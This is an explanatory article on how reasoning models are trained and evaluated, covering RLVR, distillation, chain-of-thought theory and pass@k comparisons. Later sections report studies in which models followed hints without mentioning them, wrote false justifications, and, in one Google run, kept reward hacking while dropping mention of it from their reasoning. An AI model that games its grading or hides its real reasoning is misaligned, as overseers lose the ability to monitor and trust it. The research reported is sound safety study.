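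Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Accounts from early 2025, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the final score as 71.0 percent, the figure from before DeepSeek revised its paper. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7 percent in both versions of the paper.

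The largest gains came on hard problems. On MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent. Accuracy at the three easiest levels reached 90 to 95 percent early on and stayed there.

Answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward was not based on length. Longer attempts had more room to test a result or try another method, and attempts that did so were presumably right more often. DeepSeek counted ten words that often signal checking, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. Part of that rise may be because longer answers contain more of most words.

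The model almost never wrote "wait" at first, used it occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more often after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a stage in the model's development, but much of the surge may be due to a change the developers made at step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

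R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first used SFT on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of reasoning. This made the model better at following instructions, but its AIME score was 59.0 percent, well below R1-Zero's. More RL raised the score to 74.0 percent, and further SFT and RL raised it to 79.8 percent. The conversational tone of R1's reasoning, with its frequent "I", came from the cleaned-up examples. DeepSeek cautions readers not to take this tone as a sign of humanlike intelligence.

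### How much was already in the base model?

The model must have done some checking before reinforcement learning, since the count of these words could rise five- to sevenfold only if some were there at the start. The base model also solved almost one in six AIME attempts. DeepSeek's explanation is that pretraining had exposed the model to a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning, so it could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. Some web pages in the pretraining data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it didn't include them on purpose.

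The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, to rule out copying from earlier reasoning models. Alibaba had released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. After about 10,000 training updates, Qwen2-Math-7B solved 22.3 percent of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. The improvement therefore did not require traces from o1. The model could still have learned from older sources, because textbooks and forums contain many examples of people checking their work.

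The results depend heavily on the starting model. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on AIME, and their answers became longer but repetitive. Qwen2-Math improved despite its small size, so the amount of mathematics in pretraining probably made a difference. This dependence fits the elicitation theory but doesn't prove it.

A clean repeat of R1-Zero would be harder today, because base models such as Olmo 3's have already trained on written-out reasoning.

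### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy collapse is a large fall in entropy during reinforcement learning, after which nearly every attempt looks the same. If a model uses four approaches to a problem with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28. If training leads it to use one of them 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent, the entropy falls to 0.17.

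Reinforcement learning can make a model favor one approach over another even when both are equally good. Suppose a model takes approach A 30 percent of the time, approach B 10 percent, and a wrong approach the remaining 60 percent. A and B both lead to the right answer. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.4. A small training step changes each approach's logit in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. That is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A but only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B, so A pulls further ahead because the model samples it more often.

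The loss of diversity then compounds. An approach with a probability of 10 percent has an 81 percent chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, but that chance falls to 15 percent for an approach with a probability of 1 percent, and to under 2 percent for one with a probability of 0.1 percent. Training can't reinforce an approach that never appears, even if it is the only one that works on a harder problem. A collapsed model also tends to give 16 right answers or 16 wrong ones, and both produce zero-advantage groups. As Cai and colleagues point out, some rare solutions that the base model could find may disappear.

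Sampling at a temperature of 1 during training, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, makes the model try a wider range of approaches than a lower temperature would. The KL penalty also helps if β is large enough. Collapse is a matter of degree. R1-Zero still had some variety at the end of training, since choosing its most common answer raised its AIME score by nearly nine points. Olmo's RL-Zero version also kept most of its base model's diversity.

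### Learning from another model's reasoning

Once one model can reason well, developers can train others on its written solutions. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces that it had filtered for correct answers. It then used SFT to train six smaller models on them, with no reinforcement learning. For one size it also tried the alternative, running more than 10,000 steps of RL on a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba:

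| Test | RL on the 32B base model | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

All figures are percentages for single attempts.

Distillation supplies far more information per example than RL. The average mathematics trace in DeepSeek's data was about 6,100 tokens long, and the student learns to imitate each token, whereas RL gives a single reward for the whole attempt. Distillation can also teach a line of reasoning that the student would almost never have sampled. However, it depends on a teacher that someone has to train first. The table's comparison leaves out the teacher's training, so it shows only that distillation is the better choice for a small model when a strong teacher already exists.

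Imitation has a further weakness. During training the student continues from the teacher's text, but in use it continues from its own, including mistakes that the teacher never made. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempt. The teacher then scores each token:

advantage of a token = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.5, the advantage is +0.92. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.69. Good steps can be reinforced even in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer, so the student still learns from a group of attempts that all fail. Training on this signal, averaged over the student's text, minimises KL(student ‖ teacher). Minimising the KL divergence in this direction concentrates the student on continuations the teacher is confident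 in, which the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) presents as a benefit. It also gives the student little reason to keep the teacher's rarer alternatives.

### Merging specialist teachers

Developers adopted multi-teacher distillation in 2026 largely because mixed reinforcement learning had become hard to balance. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that adding a subject leaves fewer examples of the others in each batch, which weakens the signal for every subject. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) add that gains in one area eventually reduced performance in another, and that separate teams can train specialists in parallel.

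The usual recipe starts with one model and trains a copy of it for each field. DeepSeek gave each of V4's specialists SFT and then GRPO. A single student then writes attempts in every field, and the specialist for that field scores them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, the first model built this way, fell short of its best teacher on some tests. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* includes these scores:

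| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (tool use in conversation) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The merger made the model worse at creative writing, because the best teacher there was the student's own earlier version. In web research, the student learned only about a third of what its teacher could teach. The student's small leads over its teachers in other areas are weak evidence about distillation itself, because the developers by default combine the teacher's signal with an ordinary reward for correct results.

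Teacher and student need to write in similar ways, because a better model can be a worse teacher if it assigns low probability to most of the student's text. *MOPD* (2026) replaced a mathematics teacher descended from the student's own starting model with a stronger model of different origin, and the student's results got worse. With a version of the loss that compares several likely tokens at each position, training collapsed around step 18, and scores on two tests fell below 1 percent.

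Nemotron 3 Ultra went through two rounds of distillation with more than ten teachers, and some second-round teachers started from the first round's student. The earlier student also served as a teacher in areas that no specialist covered, which protects existing skills. For a later release, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some test scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined. Of the two models in that release, only Super had this stage.

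Researchers disagree about whether the on-policy form is necessary. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says it avoids the losses that often come with averaging the specialists' weights or with mixed RL. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which well-tuned SFT on the teachers' answers did equally well and weight averaging recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) offers a likely explanation: SFT on correct answers can recover most of the gain when the specialists have stayed close to the student. Not every model is trained this way. In their June 2026 survey, Lambert and Timbers found no mention of the method in Kimi K2.5, and they describe GLM-5 as going through RL for reasoning, tool use and general tasks in turn.

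### Reinforcement learning with tools

A model writes its attempt at a mathematics problem as one piece of text. When it uses tools, it writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) treats the whole exchange as one trajectory, in which each decision depends on the results of earlier actions. GRPO still uses one reward at the end, but training adjusts the probabilities of only the tokens that the model wrote.

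MiMo's coding specialist trained on real GitHub issues. It had three tools, which let it run shell commands, edit text and declare the task finished. The reward depended on whether the repaired software passed its tests. Training covered about 120,000 such coding environments and needed more than 10,000 isolated containers running at once. The training also improved results on other tool-use tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

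For web research, the developers built questions by following links between facts outward from a starting point, so they knew the answer in advance. Web design tasks have no such answer, so a program opened the page the model had written, recorded a video of it, and passed the video to a vision model for scoring. This method again relies on a learned judge, with its weaknesses. DeepSeek had seen these weaknesses while training R1, when the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

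On a shared cluster, other jobs may interrupt an attempt before it is complete. If the system restarted interrupted attempts from scratch, short attempts would be more likely to finish, and the model would learn to write shorter ones. DeepSeek-V4's system avoids this bias by saving each token as the model writes it and resuming from the last one saved.

### What the training costs

Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Excluding pretraining, DeepSeek's whole programme, including R1 and the data for it, took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning run used about the same number of GPU-hours, for a model with a twentieth as many parameters.

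The share of compute that goes to RL varies widely. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for RLVR and 327 for all other stages combined, though training started from an existing model. Generating the attempts took more than 80 percent of the time in each RLVR step because the whole batch waited for a few very long ones. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 hours for the final RL run and about 17,200 for SFT. These figures come from open projects and can't be scaled up to estimate how much compute the leading closed laboratories use.

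Researchers have not settled what share of training compute should go to RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested models of 20 to 680 million parameters and found that RL's best share was small at low budgets and grew as the budget increased. More pretraining could still be better when the goal was to solve a problem at least once in 16 attempts. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses theory to derive a different pattern, in which RL's best share rises and then falls as the budget grows, while pretraining always gets the largest share.

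## Why do written reasoning steps help, and does the answer depend on them?

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Each layer depends on the output of the one below it, so a network with 60 layers performs 60 rounds of computation in sequence per token, however hard the question is. A longer question adds positions, which the network processes in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds.

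Each token a model writes becomes input to its first layer, so later computation can build on the result. A 60-layer network that writes 100 tokens of reasoning may therefore perform 6,000 layer computations in sequence. But each token carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Later positions can also read the activations of earlier ones, but each layer reads only what the layer below produced, so this doesn't add sequential computations. Written steps therefore help most when a problem breaks down into many small steps with short results.

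A standard example is the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The parity of 1 0 1 1 0 is 1. A model can find this by writing down the running parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so each step is simple even when the string is long. A model that answers without writing these steps has to combine all the bits within its fixed number of layers.

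### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked which problems a transformer of fixed size can solve as its input gets longer. They assumed that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Without written steps, such a transformer can still compute parity. But if a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true, it can't track five objects through an arbitrarily long series of rearrangements.

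How much a chain of thought helps a transformer depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only logarithmically, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can simulate any machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Running parity needs two states, and tracking five objects needs 120, one for each possible order. If the number of steps grows as a power of the input's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Both results for longer chains assume a slightly modified way of rescaling values between layers.

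Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed instead that numerical precision stays fixed however long the input gets. Under that stricter limit, a transformer that answers without written steps can't compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings. With T written steps, it can solve any problem a circuit of T logic gates can solve, if the size of its token vectors grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on serial tasks, such as combining many rearrangements, and found that written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

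These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The limits also apply to inputs of unbounded length, so a large network might still handle any particular length without written steps.

### Learning from rare worked solutions

Parity is hard to learn even for a network that could represent it. Knowing 49 of 50 random bits doesn't help predict the parity of all 50, so a network that has learned most of the rule still does no better than chance, and the loss provides almost no signal for improving it. When the training data includes the running parities, the network only has to learn one easy step at a time.

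In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to compute the parity of 50-bit strings. A share p of the training examples included every running parity, and the rest gave only the answer. Since even a shallow transformer can represent parity for such strings, they attribute the models' failures to too few examples rather than too few layers or parameters.

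At p = 0.75, the model quickly learned to write out the steps and get the answer right. At p = 0.25, it was still guessing after nearly 13 million examples when it always picked its most likely token. But it had learned the long solutions too, and when sampled at a temperature of 1, it wrote out the steps in a quarter of its attempts and got those right. It guessed in the other three quarters, and half of those guesses were right, for a total accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5 percent. Next-token prediction had taught the model how often each kind of answer occurs in the data.

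Picking the most likely token hid this knowledge. A long solution starts by repeating the first bit of the string, and a short answer matches that bit half the time. The model therefore wrote the first bit with a probability of 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. Only 0.25/0.625 = 40 percent of the examples that begin this way continue, so the most likely next token ended the answer. More than half continue when p exceeds one third, which is where Tsilivis and colleagues saw accuracy jump.

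RL solves this problem by changing the mix. The simplest method they tested trains the model on its own correct attempts. Long attempts are right more often than guesses, so they make up a larger share of the correct attempts than of all attempts:

new share of long solutions = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

Each round doubles the odds of a long solution. Starting from p = 0.25, one round raises the share of long solutions to 40 percent, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1 percent, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold, and the share is then 39.3 percent. In the experiments at p = 0.25, RL raised accuracy from chance to 100 percent after very few attempts, while the answers grew from 1 token to 50. GRPO did this too, with a reward only for the final answer. The same effect may have helped lengthen R1-Zero's answers.

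For a simplified model made of linear predictors, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the number of training rounds grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of long solutions. The total amount of training stays manageable as long as p doesn't shrink exponentially with the number of bits.

However, RL needs some existing ability to amplify. When it started too early in pretraining, answers sometimes got longer without becoming correct. In a similar experiment on multiplication, none of three models learned to multiply seven-digit numbers when only 10 percent of the examples showed the working, and RL couldn't help them. In some easier settings, accuracy when always choosing the most likely next token rose from about zero to 100 percent during RL. In some runs this wasn't a new ability, because sampled attempts had already been succeeding about as often as worked solutions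 appeared in the data.

The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained base model. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned it on GSM8K's school math problems, keeping only 5 percent of the worked solutions. Accuracy improved but levelled off below that of a copy trained with all the solutions. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then closed the gap quickly, even when it started after one pass through the fine-tuning data. Early in reinforcement learning the model mostly wrote short answers, and later it wrote solutions like those in the 5 percent.

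Accuracy then rose above that of the copy trained on every solution, and the model's reasoning no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the model was now drawing on pretraining, but they can't trace this in Llama's pretraining data as they can in the parity data. Their theory assumes that the data contains some good solutions, and explains how RL finds them when they are rare.

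### Do the written steps cause the answer?

A model can write steps that look like reasoning and still get its answer some other way. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how RLVR affects whether the answer depends on the steps. To measure this causal importance, they cut off the reasoning at each token, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability of its eventual answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. The score is the average difference, so a score near zero means the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

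They also measured sufficiency by deleting the answer from the reasoning and giving the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini. The reasoning counted as sufficient if that model reached the same answer with and without seeing the question. The test is lenient because it doesn't require every step to be present.

Yu and colleagues applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 40 tasks such as logic puzzles, geometry and matrix operations. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On one matrix task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

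They also trained the model to answer without any reasoning. The version that reasoned was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than this one on tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate on tasks where either score was high. So the scores indicate which tasks written reasoning helps with, and RLVR had taught the model to solve the others without it.

A little SFT before RLVR raised both scores. On eight tasks where both were close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 reasoning traces from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, leaving out the final answers. By the end of RLVR, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Adding either score to the reward also improved both, without reducing accuracy or requiring traces from a stronger model. All the models in the study had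 between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and many of the tasks did not need written steps. RLVR should be more likely to make the steps matter on problems too long to solve in a single pass through the layers.

Even when the reasoning determines the answer, much of it may come after the model has settled on that answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer through the reasoning of several families of models. The probability often jumped in a single step, well before the end, and later steps left it unchanged. Stopping at the jump shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with hardly any loss of accuracy. Some of the later steps may still be useful as checks, which don't change the answer when they find no error but might on another attempt.

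Deleting a step is not a reliable test of its importance either. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that models can often recover the answer from the remaining steps, because the reasoning is redundant.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tried more drastic changes. They interrupted correct reasoning from nine open models at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, and inserted material such as a false mathematical fact, a wrong step or a paragraph from Wikipedia. They then let the same model continue eight times. Most models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Early changes did more damage than late ones.

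The models still took their own text into account. They often wrote out a correction before going on, and the Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning at least 50 percent longer in every model. But the text so far mattered less than the ability of the model that continued it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 67 percent of problems when it took over 30 percent of the way through reasoning by QwQ-32B, a much stronger model, and on 65 percent when it continued its own reasoning. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97 percent when it took over from the small model.

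### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out what decided it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

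Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also gave an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet more RL on hard mathematics and programming problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its reasoning would disclose the hint more often. Disclosure increased at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, a New York University professor who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, says the chances that current training rewards faithful reasoning are "not very high".

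In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

Following a hint takes almost no computation, so a model can do it in a single pass without writing it down. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that a model may be unable to hide its real reasoning on harder ones. The expressivity results partly support the second point, because if a calculation needs more serial rounds than the network has layers, some of the intermediate results have to pass through the text. But the theorems don't imply that those results must be in a form people can read.

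### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

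Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If both measures count the same hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

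A model can avoid such a penalty by not hacking or by not writing about it, and training reinforces whichever works. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related text stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty was the cause. The affected run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

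Models also differ in how much control they have over their reasoning even when no such accident has occurred. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability.

### What "wait" means in a reasoning trace

A model can write "wait" or "let me check" in reaction to unfamiliar text as well as to an error, so these phrases do not always show that it is unsure. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify sentences by whether they expressed doubt about the reasoning so far. In undisturbed reasoning, 15 percent did. After most of the insertions, the share rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences. One model wrote "Wait" after a correct step that another model had supplied, then confirmed that the step was right.

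Such words can affect the result. On logic problems, the researchers added "Wait" directly after the inserted material. The share of problems on which most continuations succeeded rose by 20.5 percentage points when that material was the start of an unrelated chain of thought, inserted early. For the other early changes, it rose by 0.6 to 3.2 points.

The clearest evidence that expressed doubt doesn't measure a model's confidence comes from a paraphrasing experiment. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, which removed many of the hesitations and left only 7 percent of sentences expressing doubt. When the original models continued from the paraphrase, they were similarly assertive, expressing doubt in 8 percent of their sentences. They also made more mistakes, and several stopped much sooner. The problem and the steps already taken were the same, so the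 models had no better grounds for confidence than before.

How much doubt a trace expresses therefore depends partly on style, which a model can pick up from its SFT examples. RLVR doesn't correct for this, because its reward doesn't depend on how confident the model sounds. Penalizing hesitation might remove the hesitant wording but leave the uncertainty, much as Google's penalty removed talk of shortcuts but left the shortcuts. Google's run didn't test a penalty on hesitation, however. A trace without hesitation is weak evidence that the answer is right. To check a particular "I'm not sure", one can sample several answers from that point in the trace.

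## Do reasoning models solve more problems than their base models, given many attempts?

RLVR raises the share of problems that a model solves on its first attempt. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may more often find solutions that its base model found only occasionally. To find out which, Yue, Chen and colleagues gave base models and their RLVR versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). The RLVR versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models usually solved more with tens or hundreds.

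### Where the curves cross

The mathematics experiments used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the RLVR versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that applied GRPO directly to base models and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models with strong AIME results. The six tests ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024. Further experiments on programming and on mathematics with images started from models that already had some post-training.

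In most tests, the models sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Sampling excluded the least likely tokens, which together held about 5 percent of the probability. The base models and their RLVR versions got the same prompts, without worked examples. Many of the base models' answers were badly formatted or made no sense, but with enough attempts they also produced correct ones.

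On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 2 percent of its attempts. Its RLVR version solves eight of them on 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other two. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2 percent and the RLVR version 72 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model scores about 99 percent and the RLVR version 80 percent.

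Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B through its training on 2,000 competition problems:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss at 256 attempts came later. Stopping early would have kept nearly all the gain. On MATH-500, however, the model trained for 150 steps still scored one point higher than the base model at 256 attempts.

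Entropy collapse accounts for only part of the drop in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RLVR model until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model stayed ahead.

### What the base model's samples contain

The starting models also solved almost every problem that their RLVR versions solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, and its RLVR version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and its RLVR version solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

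Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also compared the solutions using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token))

A model has low perplexity on text to which it assigns high probability. For two AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B and its RLVR version each generated 16 answers, and the base model then assigned probabilities to all of them. Its perplexity on the RLVR answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers, so the RLVR answers were typical of what the base model would write.

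A solution's low perplexity under the base model is weak evidence that the base model would produce it, because perplexity is based on an average over tokens and can stay low even when one step is very unlikely. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on a single token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token adds 9.2 to the total negative log-probability but only 0.0092 to the average, so the perplexity rises by less than 1 percent even though the base model would almost never take that step.

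Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, with easily guessed problems removed, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for four of six.

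By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on its solutions, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns learned from DeepSeek-R1.

From this evidence they infer that the RLVR models' reasoning paths were already in the base models' output distribution, and that the base model limits what the RLVR model can do. They apply this only to current methods, and suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might get past that limit. The pass@k results directly support the narrower claim that, on these tests, base models given enough attempts solve about as many problems as their RLVR versions, or more. The claim about reasoning paths also depends on perplexities for two problems and on a few dozen problems checked by hand.

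### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a right final answer even if the reasoning is wrong. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing blindly 1,024 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting the right one at least once. Models guess better than that, so they are even more likely to reach a right answer without sound reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AIME 2024 about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly treated the rhombus as a square and made another mistake about where the diagonals meet, but still got the right answer, 480.

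Wen and colleagues used a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They calculated it with the usual pass@k formula, replacing the number of correct answers with the number of attempts that met both conditions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version. They used a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to grade each chain of thought three times, and checked some difficult cases by hand.

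The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RLVR model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier tests, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva. The judge's instructions listed missing steps as errors, which may also have favoured the RLVR model's style, since a terse but sound solution from the base model could fail.

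Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20 percent of attempts use correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 10 percent. The average reward is 0.26. In a large group, GRPO gives attempts with correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.46 and those with faulty reasoning −0.36. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does.

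This argument is compatible with sharpening, since correct reasoning must appear in some attempts before training can reinforce it. Individual lucky guesses still receive a positive advantage. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model answered most of the easier training questions almost perfectly after 180 steps, but many of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

Guessing can't easily explain the programming results, because a program that passes a full set of tests is hard to produce by luck. But the programming evidence is mixed. AceReason-Nemotron, another RLVR model, kept its lead with up to 1,024 attempts on a newer version of one of the same programming tests, according to its developers, whom Wen and colleagues cite.

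### What a finite number of attempts can show

If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate may still be above zero. Cai and colleagues derive an upper bound with 95 percent confidence, assuming independent attempts:

success rate ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/256) = 1.2 percent

After 1,024 failed attempts, the bound is 0.3 percent. The same calculation applies to problems that an RLVR model seems to have lost the ability to solve. A "reasoning boundary" measured by pass@256 therefore separates common solutions from rare ones, and it shifts with the number of attempts.

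Reliability matters in its own right, especially in long tasks. If a task takes 50 steps in a row and a base model gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 98 percent, the model completes the task on 36 percent of attempts. Training can therefore make a task feasible in practice even when the base model was already able to do every step.

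Results on small tests are noisy. In AIME 2024, a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) finds that most reported crossings, where the base model overtakes the reasoning model as attempts increase, aren't statistically established at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. These limits can also cut off one model's answers more often than the other's. With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, the crossing was real for two models with 1.5 billion parameters, somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, but did not occur for two models with 7 billion.

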